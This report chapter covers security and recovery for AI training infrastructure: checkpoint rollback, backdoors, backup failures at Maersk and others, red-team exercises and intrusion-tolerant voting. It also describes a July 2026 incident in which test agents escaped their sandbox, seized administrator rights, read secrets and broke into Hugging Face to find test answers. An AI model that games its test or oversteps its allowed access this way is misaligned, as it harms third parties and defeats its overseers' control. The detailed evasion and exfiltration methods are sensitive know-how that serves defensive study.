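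Recovery is harder if the intruder was in the cluster during training, because the cluster may have produced and signed a bad checkpoint. An independent engineer can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source code and comparing the results. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that this fails for trained models because chips add numbers in slightly different orders, which changes the rounding, and the differences grow over millions of steps. Two runs therefore end with different weights even if nobody tampered with either, so a mismatch isn't proof of an attack. The paper suggests recomputing the steps that give identical results, such as preparing data, and using attestation only for the training itself. Nobody has yet done this for the largest training runs.

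Testing the model's behaviour cannot reliably rule out a backdoor, because the backdoor may respond only to a phrase that the testers never try. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) concludes that backdoors are hard to find and even harder to remove, since nobody can inspect weights entry by entry. It adds that weights cannot be rolled back to a clean state. That is true for a company that downloaded a finished model, but a developer that kept older checkpoints can return to one.

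### Choosing a checkpoint and counting the cost

The right checkpoint to restore is the last one saved before the intruder could have changed the training code, the data or the cluster. It may have been saved long before anyone noticed the intrusion, but also well after the intruder first entered the company's network.

Suppose a developer trains on 20,000 accelerators that cost $3 an hour each and saves a checkpoint every two hours. An hour of training costs $60,000 and a day costs $1.44 million. If rebuilding leaves the cluster idle for five days, the idle time costs $7.2 million.

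| Event | Training to repeat | Cost of repeating it | Cost of idle time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crash | 1 hour on average | $60,000 | Negligible | $60,000 |
| Intruder could change the run for 4 days | 4 days | $5.8 million | $7.2 million | $13.0 million |
| Intruder could change the run for 14 days | 14 days | $20.2 million | $7.2 million | $27.4 million |
| Intruder could change the run for 122 days | 122 days | $175.7 million | $7.2 million | $182.9 million |

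The last two rows use Mandiant's median dwell times for all intrusions and for espionage. Good logs can reduce the cost. If an intruder entered the office network 14 days ago but the logs show no access to the training systems until four days ago, the developer saves $14.4 million. The totals exclude the delay to the model's release, which may cost more than the computing.

The developer also needs a checkpoint from before the intrusion. A checkpoint that lets training resume is larger than the weights alone, say 10 terabytes. If the developer saves one every two hours, keeping them all for 122 days would take 14.6 petabytes. Keeping all checkpoints from the last two days and one a day from the rest of that period would take 1.4 petabytes and add at most a day of repeated training. The old checkpoints need as much protection as the newest.

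Often nobody will know whether the intruder changed anything. If the developer puts the chance that the model was altered at 5 per cent, discarding 14 days of training at a cost of $20.2 million is worthwhile only if an altered model would do more than about $400 million of harm. A model that will write code for thousands of companies could plausibly do that much, but a small internal experiment could not. The developer also has to check the code and data before repeating the training, or the retrained model may end up with the same backdoor.

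### NotPetya at Maersk

A developer can go back to an old checkpoint only if the checkpoint and the systems needed to find and open it have survived. In 2017, the Danish shipping company Maersk, which operated nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity (Columbia SIPA, 2022), lost backups along with the systems they copied.

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya reached Maersk through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by companies that do business in Ukraine. The attackers, whom Western governments identified as Russian military intelligence, had taken over the program's update system. NotPetya combined EternalBlue, a stolen NSA tool that exploited a Windows flaw, with Mimikatz, which collects passwords from a computer's memory, so it could use passwords from an unpatched machine to enter patched ones.

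NotPetya crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reports that only eight of 3,492 computers in Copenhagen still worked. Microsoft broke the encryption, but staff would have had to decrypt each computer separately, so Maersk had to rebuild.

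Maersk had backups of almost all its servers, between three and seven days old, but no backups of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 servers that recorded who could use which systems. The controllers constantly copied their data to one another, so any one could have been used to restore the rest. This protected Maersk against a fire in one building but not against malware that reached all the controllers at once.

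One Maersk domain controller, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. According to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018), the connection was too slow to send the data to England and nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who carried it to London. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* cautions that this account comes from journalism, not an official forensic report.

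Maersk's chairman said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. Maersk estimated the financial effect at $250 million to $300 million.

A backup that the live system can overwrite is likely to fail with it. Automatic copying copies deletions and malicious changes too, and an intruder with an administrator's password can often erase the backup server. At least one copy should be offline, or on storage that blocks changes for a fixed period and has separate administrators. AI developers may do this for checkpoints but forget the systems around them. An encrypted checkpoint is useless without the identity service's records, the control plane's settings and the decryption keys. These files are small enough to copy every day, but the keys should be split among several custodians so that the backup does not become an easy target. NIST also recommends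 checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them.

### Working by hand in Norway and Ukraine

The Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro was better prepared when ransomware hit it on 19 March 2019. The attackers had entered about three months earlier through an infected email that appeared to come from a customer. Hydro isolated its plants, and workers kept many of them running with manual controls and printed orders, helped by retired colleagues who remembered the old procedures. The company had usable backups and refused to pay the ransom. Even so, recovery took weeks in some parts of the business, and the attack cost roughly $70 million.

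On 23 December 2015, intruders used stolen credentials to open circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. But the intruders had also overwritten firmware in devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies had to replace those devices and operate parts of the grid manually for months.

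Both cases show the value of a fallback that doesn't depend on the compromised network. A developer can continue a basic service during a rebuild by keeping an older model ready on separate machines with separate logins. Staff can also disconnect an enclave by hand, as long as someone who knows which cable to pull is always in the building.

### What a second site protects against

Cloud companies guard against local accidents by dividing each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power, cooling and networks. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged infrastructure near a site in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three Emirati zones went offline, and that AWS had designed the region to survive losing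 only one. Water from fire suppression added to the damage.

After the March strikes, AWS began advising customers in Bahrain to move elsewhere, and most did before a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline (Reuters, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). In September, AWS said it could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Customers with copies in several zones of the Bahrain region lost them all, because the same war threatened every zone.

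Distance solves that problem, but not those caused by shared software and administrators:

| Event | Second site in the same region | Distant site with a shared identity service | Distant site with its own identity service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in one building | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| War or flood across the region | May fail too | Survives | Survives |
| Intruder takes over the first site's identity service | Fails too | Fails too | Survives if it doesn't trust the first site's administrators |
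| Malicious update from a shared supplier | Fails too | Fails too | Fails too if it installs the update |
| Theft of model weights | One more place to steal them | One more place to steal them | One more place to steal them |

A developer can reduce the danger from suppliers by installing updates at the second site a few days after the first, though this leaves known flaws unpatched there for longer. Urgent security fixes need an exception to this delay, but should still get a quick test on isolated machines first.

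The strikes have already affected plans for AI infrastructure. Reuters reported in September that the Emirates were considering spreading a major AI data-centre project over several places and building parts of it underground. Dispersal makes it harder for one attack to destroy the computing capacity. It can also give thieves more targets, so a developer could keep only encrypted checkpoints at the reserve sites and store the keys elsewhere until it needs them.

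## The July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past their network isolation through a shared internal service and then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. No person directed them, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

Both companies had several layers of defence, and both have explained in unusual detail how those layers performed. Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July and a much fuller one, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI later published a technical report that dates many events to the minute.

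### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI ran each test in its own container, without direct internet access. The tests needed software packages, so an internal service fetched them from public sites. By design, many research workloads used the same credential for this service.

| Layer | What happened to it | Cause shared with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| A separate container for each test | Failed on 9 July, when two agents independently took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox | None reported |
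| Block on direct internet access | Held on 9 July against an agent that tried to connect directly, but did not cover indirect routes | Indirect route to the internet |
| Package service | Failed repeatedly between May and July | A credential common to many workloads, and an indirect route to the internet |
| Web cache giving some workloads supervised internet access | Let agents in an unrelated workload write to an outside website in May | Indirect route to the internet |
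| Limits on cluster permissions | Failed on 19 July, when agents became administrators of a cluster | Broad cluster credentials |
| Secrets store | Failed on 19 July, when agents read 956 secrets | Broad cloud credentials |
| Monitoring | Raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | None, but staff let the tests continue after the first alert |
| Separation from customers' systems | Intact, with no effect on customer data or products | None |

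Every test could reach the package service, and the package service could reach the internet. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* observes that a dependency the rules allowed became a path to the internet. A designer who had removed that service on paper, as in the exercise for finding common-cause failures, would have seen network isolation fail for every test at once.

Most of the harm from the shared credential came in June, when agents used it as a starting point for gaining administrator rights over the service. Staff withdrew it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July and rebuilt the service. But they left another shared cause of failure, because the rebuilt service could still fetch content from the internet for machines that had no access of their own. Testing resumed on 7 July, and an agent reached an outside website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

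*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which OpenAI attributed part of the later spread through its cluster to service accounts with more permissions than they needed. The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. Prevention and detection therefore shared a weakness too, since an intruder with those credentials might have been able to interfere with the monitoring.

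### Three weeks of warnings

OpenAI's sensors detected the agents well before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents getting internet access against the rules.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about a scan of the research network | Traced it to the hacking test and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The package service failed under the agents' heavy use, and responders found that someone had administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to its maker, JFrog |
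| 7 July | Nothing further | Resumed the tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual requests to the identity system | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them, and realised that both companies were investigating the same intrusion |

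The decision on 27 June is understandable, because a network scan during a hacking test has an obvious innocent explanation, but it is harder to defend. Responders could have judged the alert more easily if the test had come with a written list of machines it was allowed to contact and an instruction to stop it if it contacted any others. Stopping that run would not by itself have removed the separate flaw that agents used in July, but a full investigation might have uncovered the compromised package service eight days sooner.

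The clean-up in early July was technically competent but too narrow. Responders found an intruder with administrator rights and treated the problem as a flaw in one product. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' activity was not apparent to its incident response leaders at the time. It also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

On 19 July, detection was fast, but the decision to stop the agents was slow. The alert came at 12:03. By 14:43 the agents were reading the secrets store, by 15:59 they had full control of a host, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 and deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning. In terms of the time budget, the agents reached the secrets less than three hours after the alert, and the decision to stop them took about twice as long.

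### Hugging Face's layers

Hugging Face processes datasets that anyone can upload, so outsiders could already send input to its production machines. Two companies that sell security services have published detailed summaries of Hugging Face's July timeline, noze in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* and Delinea in *Every credential was a read* (2026).

| Layer | What happened to it | Cause shared with other layers |
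|---|---|---|
| Filter on the web addresses that datasets could load from | Held against every forbidden address, but did not cover the inputs the agents tried next | None |
| Containers for processing datasets | Failed, and agents ran code on 41 production workers | None reported |
| Rules on what containers may do in a cluster | Missing, so nothing rejected a container with full access to its host | None |
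| Separation of containers from their host's cloud identity | Missing, so a container could obtain its host's credentials | Broad cluster credentials |
| Secrets store | Failed, and one read exposed 136 keys | Broad cluster credentials |
| Separation between clusters | Failed | One credential, common to the clusters, with administrator rights |
| Private company network | Failed | Its key was among the 136 |
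| Checks on code changes and releases | Intact, with no unauthorised change in any release | None |
| Monitoring | Produced signals in several places but did not rank them as urgent | None |

The store of 136 keys was the main reason these layers could fail together. It held both the key to the private network and the credential that worked across clusters, so an intruder who could read it had a way past two other barriers. Layers like these have a large positive covariance in the joint-failure formula, so counting them as three separate obstacles overstates the protection.

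Hugging Face had mistakenly given the cross-cluster credential administrator rights. According to Delinea, the agents used it to become administrators of two clusters within one second. Delinea also points out that the agents never had to defeat a login check, because they kept finding valid credentials on machines they already controlled. Delinea sells credential management products and has an interest in this reading, but Hugging Face's own admissions support it.

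One of the missing barriers was a block on containers reaching the host's identity service, which Wiz had recommended after its 2024 test of Hugging Face's service for running models. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked that access for the whole cluster that processes datasets only after the July intrusion. When a company fixes a weakness found in testing, it should check its other clusters for the same weakness.

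### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

An AI system that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts exposed the intrusion by linking several signals. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) confirms that Hugging Face detected and contained the breach before OpenAI contacted the company.

The two summaries differ on what slowed the response. noze says the signals were not linked during the attack, whereas Delinea reports that the system linked them correctly but then failed to escalate. Both say the alerts had too low a priority. The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters. The security team had already cut network access by the time of the agents' last recorded action, at 14:14 on Monday, about 46 hours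 after the first command.

OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. AI agents work the same hours every day, so a developer that runs them over the weekend needs someone on duty who can stop them.

The volume of activity made the intrusion hard to investigate. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an online replay of the attack, records 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, including 7,677 on the busiest day, or one every 11 seconds. The total includes actions on outside machines that Hugging Face could reconstruct only later, from the agents' own logs. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so a team watching for refused attempts would probably have had plenty of warning.

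Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. The team first tried commercial models, but investigators had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

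Hugging Face advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident. This advice especially suits AI developers, because their logs may contain secrets they would not want to send to a competitor. Hugging Face adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

The analysis also affected how completely the company could replace its credentials. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets involved, because the rest were encoded. A team relying on that search would have left the rest unreplaced.

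The agents' own records can also mislead investigators. In a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed, security leaders warn that AI agents can unintentionally fabricate large amounts of evidence. One of them, writing for the training organisation SANS, concludes that rebuilding from known-good copies is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly imaginary.

### What the agents reached and what they left unchanged

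At Hugging Face, the agents copied four private code repositories and read an internal database. They collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging platform. Delinea reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets of test solutions.

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or applications, and the software it publishes matched the expected fingerprints. The database's audit log showed no changes, and network records showed no bulk copying from it. OpenAI found that agents had planted a false copy of a trusted program in its package service, but it found no evidence that any machine had run the copy.

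The companies' accounts do not match exactly. OpenAI describes administrator-equivalent access to one Hugging Face cluster and a privileged container in another. According to Delinea's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, the agents reached most of the clusters that accepted the shared credential. A designer should plan for the broader access, because an intruder could have used the credential on any cluster that accepted it.

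OpenAI's report describes no theft of model weights, so the intrusion did not test the kind of bandwidth cap proposed for weight enclaves. Such a cap would have done little here, because the largest file OpenAI lists was 731 megabytes, which a line limited to 1 megabit per second can carry in under two hours.

### Rebuilding

Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

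OpenAI had more to rebuild because its first clean-up was incomplete. Key material that agents had left in the package service on 13 July was still readable on 19 July, and agents in a different test used it to regain administrator rights. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised, and started rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage.

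OpenAI also had to contain the models. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all workloads using the family of research models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found another copy running. An inventory of which models were running, and where, would have made the shutdown faster and more certain. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys.

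### New designs, finished and promised

OpenAI says it learned that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls across prevention, detection and mitigation. It now assumes that agents may find unknown flaws and attack the controls themselves. Its report lists the resulting work under "Changes made", although the wording shows that much of it was still in progress.

| Change | Company | Status in the company's account |
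|---|---|---|
| Remove the package service from the research container environment | OpenAI | Done after the intrusion |
| Run high-risk code only in virtual-machine sandboxes | OpenAI | Required |
| Isolate high-risk workloads at both the sandbox and the cluster | OpenAI | In place |
| Monitor models' written reasoning and page staff day and night about the most severe alerts | OpenAI | Running for frontier training and evaluations, with wider coverage under way |
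| Limit research clusters to approved outside destinations | OpenAI | Under way |
| Add tripwires and more sensors on hosts | OpenAI | Under way |
| Stop all tests of one type with a single tool | OpenAI | In development |
| Test defences continuously with its own models | OpenAI | In development |
| Define who may pause a model or approve its return | OpenAI | Promised |
| Restrict what containers may do in a cluster | Hugging Face | In place |
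| Narrow containers' access to credentials by blocking the host's identity service | Hugging Face | In place |
| Page a responder within minutes, any day of the week | Hugging Face | In place |

The two layers of network isolation address the failure most directly. If an agent takes over its sandbox, the cluster's controls should still block its traffic. OpenAI says it designed the controls so that workloads and compromised services cannot change their own network boundaries. It has not said whether the two layers have separate administrators and login services. The agents became cluster administrators on 19 July. If that role can change the settings of both layers, the second layer adds much less protection than it appears to in the table.

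OpenAI's new rule for its reasoning monitors may be as valuable as any of the technical changes. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Had this rule been in force, staff would have paused the tests by about 13:00 on 19 July, well before the agents read the secrets. Responders would also now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they did so because they saw no need to stop it.

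OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so the next incident will be a fairer test. A human intruder also leaves no written reasoning to monitor.

### How far the case can be generalised

The incident shows that failures of this kind can happen at a leading AI developer, but not how often they happen or how many other attacks the same layers stopped. It is probably not typical, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of this kind the company has identified from its models. One case also cannot establish which missing measure would have prevented the intrusion, because agents often found another route when one was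 closed.

The agents were unusual intruders because they started inside OpenAI's research environment and were looking for test answers. The damage was modest partly because of that goal and partly because of the defences. A saboteur with the same access to Hugging Face's clusters could have done far more harm. Much of the case still applies to human attackers. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports Hugging Face's view that people could have found and used the same weaknesses, and that the agents differed mainly in speed.

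Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings. The research organisation METR (2026) examined the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI, but its review did not cover OpenAI's investigation, OpenAI's planned remedies or the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a security vendor, describes 510 files that the agents had stored on public pages. The files provide independent evidence of what the agents did, but cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

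The evidence is strongest where OpenAI and Hugging Face report their own mistakes, since neither had much reason to invent a shared administrator credential or an alert that staff dismissed. The evidence for the remedies is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI has published a test of its new isolation, and the company's account does not show that the two layers would fail independently.

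## Testing the layers by attacking from inside

A developer can test its layers before an intruder does by using a red team, people or programs authorised to attack a system to test its defences. A test that starts outside a strong perimeter may reveal little about what lies behind it. CISA (2023) described an assessment of a large critical-infrastructure organisation with more than three million internet addresses, none of which gave the red team an easy way in. A test of the perimeter alone could have ended there with a good report. The team then sent tailored emails to seven employees. Two accepted an invitation to a virtual meeting, which led them to a web page where they downloaded and ran the team's program. Within the three-month assessment, the team took over the servers that control who can log in to the network.

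In an assumed-breach exercise, the organisation gives the testers a foothold, such as a working login on an engineer's laptop, instead of having them break in. It also sets a goal, such as reading a checkpoint. A few "trusted agents" on the staff know about the exercise and can stop it, but the people who watch for intruders don't know about it.

The testers write down the time, account and machine for every step. Afterwards the trusted agents add when a sensor first recorded the step, when a person first noticed it and when somebody acted. The developer needs a new sensor if none recorded the step, but if a sensor raised an alert that nobody read, another sensor will only add to the alerts waiting to be read.

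When a layer stops the testers, the trusted agents should note which one, then give the testers access to the other side and let them continue. Otherwise the layers behind it go untested. The agents should also distinguish between a layer that stopped the testers and a test that ran out of time. CISA's team had two target systems in that assessment. A second login check blocked it from one, and time ran out before it could carry out a plausible plan for reaching the other, so the second system's defences remained untested.

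### What CISA's red teams found

CISA (2024) published an assessment of a federal agency in July, and in November it released *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, on another critical-infrastructure organisation. Both infrastructure organisations had asked to be tested, but the federal agency got no notice because CISA wanted to measure how long a state attacker could stay hidden.

| | Infrastructure organisation, tested in 2022 | Federal agency, tested in 2023 | Infrastructure organisation, reported in November 2024 |
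|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Phishing emails | An unpatched web server and, separately, a phishing email | A program left on a web server after an earlier security test |
| Spread | An ordinary user with administrator rights on a server, then forged login tickets | An old password file on a shared drive, then an administrator's stolen session | 61 private keys and a password in users' shared home folders |
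| Furthest reach | Workstations connected to the target systems | The agency's entire Windows network and a machine at a partner organisation | Several sensitive systems and a dashboard for industrial equipment |
| Detection | None during the hidden phase | None by the security team until CISA told it after five months | Much of the activity on Linux machines after CISA reported the way in, but little on Windows |

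At the federal agency and the organisation in the November 2024 report, the teams moved mainly by using credentials that staff had left accessible. Two of the federal agency's most powerful accounts had passwords more than eight years old. In the 2022 test, the team found no useful credentials on shared drives, and instead took them from a server's memory and forged login tickets. Good credential practice slowed the teams down. They could not crack any of the passwords for 610 service accounts at one infrastructure organisation or 115 at the other. At the federal agency, the team entered one compartment through the web server and controlled every server in it, but could not move into the Windows network until it obtained Windows credentials another way.

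CISA concluded that the organisation in its November 2024 report relied too heavily on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches for hostile activity on individual machines. The team evaded it by avoiding patterns the software recognised and by making files too large for it to upload for analysis. Some older machines had no EDR, and the team stayed on them undetected throughout. Staff had also never properly set up a system to inspect traffic between the public-facing servers and the internal network. Defenders did find the team on Linux machines, by using records of network traffic and noticing that an administrator's key was in use at unusual times and for unusually long periods.

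Host sensors were still worth having. The organisation ran two EDR products on its workstations. The team had prepared for the one it knew about, but the other stopped the team's phishing programs. This is good evidence for using different products, although nobody read an alert that the second product also raised.

The federal agency had several kinds of sensor and still missed the intrusion. According to CISA, a bug in one of the team's tools sent out 8 gigabytes in an afternoon, and the agency's software did not flag it. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model compressed by a factor of 14 would take 18 afternoons to send out. Defenders later wrote rules to recognise one of the team's tools. The rules found similar copies of that tool but none of the six other kinds the team used. Defenders could reconstruct the whole intrusion only by combining records from hosts, the internal network, outgoing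 connections and logins.

How the agency organised its staff mattered as much as its equipment. System administrators spent weeks looking into strange network behaviour without the security team knowing. They also captured evidence on machines the red team controlled, so the red team saw what they were doing and moved elsewhere. The agency did not monitor one common route for outgoing data because staff thought their parent organisation was doing so.

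At the two infrastructure organisations, the teams ended their tests with 13 conspicuous actions meant to provoke a response. In the 2022 test, ten got no reaction. The table compares some of the results.

| Provocation | Tested in 2022 | Reported in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Send out 1 gigabyte of mock sensitive data | No reaction | A proxy probably blocked it whole, but it got out in blocks of 100 megabytes |
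| Create an account with administrator rights over the whole network | No reaction | Missed because somebody had disabled the alert, then caught once staff enabled it |
| Connect a login server directly to an outside machine | No reaction | No reaction |
| Put a well-known malicious file on a login server | Antivirus software removed it | Security software removed it |
| Simulate ransomware | Four users reported it | Two of nine users reported it |

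Software handled the familiar malicious file in both cases, but activity that looked like administration mostly went unnoticed. The mock theft also shows the weakness of limiting the size of each transfer. A thief could send the same 2-terabyte model uncompressed in 20,000 blocks of 100 megabytes, so the limit has to cover the total amount sent.

Three cases are too few to show how common such failures are, and none of the organisations was an AI developer. But the 2022 organisation tested itself regularly, and CISA considered its security mature. Between them, the teams used login servers, shared drives and tools that administer thousands of machines, and AI developers have all of these too.

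### A test plan for an AI cluster

Four exercises would cover the main routes to a developer's model weights. The criteria below restate rules from the SL5 draft, such as signed code and two-person approval, as results a tester can observe. The time limits are examples.

| Foothold | Goal | The barriers pass if | Monitoring passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher's account, already logged in | Read a protected checkpoint | The testers see no weights that the researcher may not see, and cannot supply the second approval | A person notices before the testers enter another compartment |
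| Administrator control of one serving machine | Reach another compartment or send the model out | Only approved connections work, and the cap on outgoing data holds | A refused connection or a halt in logging reaches a person within five minutes |
| Control of the package mirror, an internal copy of public software libraries | Run a harmless marked program in the weight enclave | Every machine rejects the program because it lacks a valid signature | The first rejection raises an alert that names the package |
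| A file of dummy weights inside the enclave | Copy it to an outside machine | The combined rate over all routes stays under the cap | Staff disconnect the enclave before 1 per cent of a compressed model could have left |

The test should start from a researcher's account that has already passed the second login check, because a thief can steal a live session. The testers should first search home folders, scripts and shared drives, where CISA's teams found many of the credentials they obtained. If the testers find a key that gives access to the weights, the defences have failed the test, even if the testers never use the key.

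The serving machine needs the model's weights to run, so reading them there does not count as a failure. Engineers should load a model whose weights are already public, so that nothing can leak, and see what else the testers can reach. The testers should try to get into checkpoint storage, the management network and the control plane, and to hide data in the model's answers.

Engineers should run the package test a second time with the marked program signed, as if an intruder had stolen the signing key. The program will then start, and testers can measure what else it can reach. They should also try to reach the internet through the mirror from an isolated machine, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

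For the trial transfer, a file of random numbers is a good stand-in for compressed weights, because it cannot be compressed further. The testers should try sending it as a single file, in small blocks, to several destinations at once, and through less obvious routes such as the log stream and any backup line. They do not have to finish the transfer, because a few hours are enough to measure the rate.

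The bandwidth cap determines how long staff have to respond. A 2-terabyte model compressed by a factor of 14 is 143 gigabytes, 1 per cent of which is 1.4 gigabytes. Sending that 1 per cent takes 3.2 hours at 1 megabit per second and 19 minutes at 10 megabits per second. At 1 gigabit per second it takes 11 seconds, too little time for any team of people to respond and pass the test. The testers should repeat the transfer at a tenth of the cap, because a thief may try to stay below the level that triggers an alert.

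Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to hold when other defences fail, so at least one trial should give the testers administrator rights on every machine in the enclave and leave the alerts switched off. The cap fails the trial if the testers can raise it from inside.

The testers also have to clean up. In CISA's November 2024 report, the intruders probably got in through something left over from the organisation's own programme for outside researchers to report flaws. The trusted agents should keep a list of every account, file and program the testers add, and have someone else confirm that each one is gone.

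### Replicas that outvote an intruder

The exercises so far test whether a developer can keep an intruder out of a service or notice one inside it. Engineers can also build a service that keeps giving correct answers while an intruder controls part of it. *Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (Babay, Schultz and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of such a system, called Spire. In an ordinary power grid, one central server collects readings from substations and sends commands to equipment such as circuit breakers. A backup can take over if the server breaks down, but an intruder who controls the server controls the equipment. Spire runs several copies of the server, called replicas, which must agree on each command.

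A simple majority is not enough, because a compromised replica can tell different things to different partners. Suppose there are *n* replicas, of which an intruder may control *f*, while engineers may be restoring another *k*. Spire has to keep working when all of these are silent, so a decision can require at most *n* − *f* − *k* votes. To rule out two contradictory decisions, any two groups large enough to decide must share at least one honest replica, which will not vote for both. They must therefore overlap in at least *f* + 1 members. Two groups of *n* − *f* − *k* members, drawn from *n* replicas, share at least *n* − 2*f* − 2*k*, which gives:

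*n* − 2*f* − 2*k* ≥ *f* + 1, so *n* ≥ 3*f* + 2*k* + 1

| Compromised (*f*) | Being restored (*k*) | Replicas needed | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 |

With five replicas instead of six, if one were compromised and another were being restored, only three sound replicas would be left, so three votes would have to be enough for a decision. Two groups of three might have just one member in common, and that member might be the compromised one. The intruder could then get one group to open a breaker and the other to keep it closed.

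The arithmetic assumes that breaking into one replica does not make it easier to break into the next. If the replicas were identical, the same attack would work on all of them, as it did on the three processors in the Triconex controllers. Spire therefore uses a compiler that randomly rearranges each replica's program without changing what it does, so an attack that works on one is very unlikely to work on another. A patient intruder could still break into them one by one, so the full design regularly takes each replica down and restores it from a clean copy with a new arrangement.

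### The red team against Spire

In spring 2017 a team from Sandia National Laboratories attacked two control systems at another US government laboratory. One was a commercial product that engineers had set up following NIST's recommended best practices. The other was Spire with four replicas, enough to tolerate one intrusion but too few for automatic restoration.

The team started in an office network that a firewall separated from the control equipment. Within a few hours it got through to the commercial system, copied the configuration of the device that operated the breakers, and replaced that configuration with its own. With direct access to the control network, it also sent false readings to the operators' screen and blocked the true ones.

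Against Spire, the team saw nothing useful from the office network and after a couple of hours asked for a place on the control network. Its attacks from there also failed. On the third day the organisers gave the team control of one replica and the source code. The team shut down that replica's communications, which had no effect on the service. It then tried modified software and known flaws in the operating system. Even with full administrator rights on the replica, the team did not disrupt Spire.

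Babay and colleagues built Spire themselves, and they caution that the attacking team might have done damage with more time. They credit much of the result to ordinary precautions, such as fixed tables of network addresses, encrypted traffic, an up-to-date operating system and a direct cable to the breaker controller. The commercial system lacked some of these, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of voting. The last day provides the best evidence for voting itself, but it covers only one compromised replica for a short time.

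In early 2018, a version with six replicas controlled three real breakers for six days at a disused power plant. It reacted faster than the plant's commercial system, but nobody attacked it. The project's own page, JHU DSN's *Spire*, reports that a version for substations withstood another Sandia attack in 2022. That version uses a different protocol to make one narrow decision very quickly. After tuning the operating system for speed, Bommareddy, Khan and colleagues (2022) found in *Real-Time Byzantine Resilient Power Grid Infrastructure* that the substation version met its limit of about 4 milliseconds in all of a million trials, with one of its four relays compromised and another out of service.

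### AI services that could use voting

Voting suits small services whose answers must be right, such as an authorisation service. If six replicas voted on whether a job could read a checkpoint, an intruder who controlled one could neither grant the permission nor block it. Voting could also protect the list of approved software, the record of who approved a transfer and the order of entries in a log. Spire allows 100 to 200 milliseconds for a command at a control centre, and a training job can easily wait that long to start.

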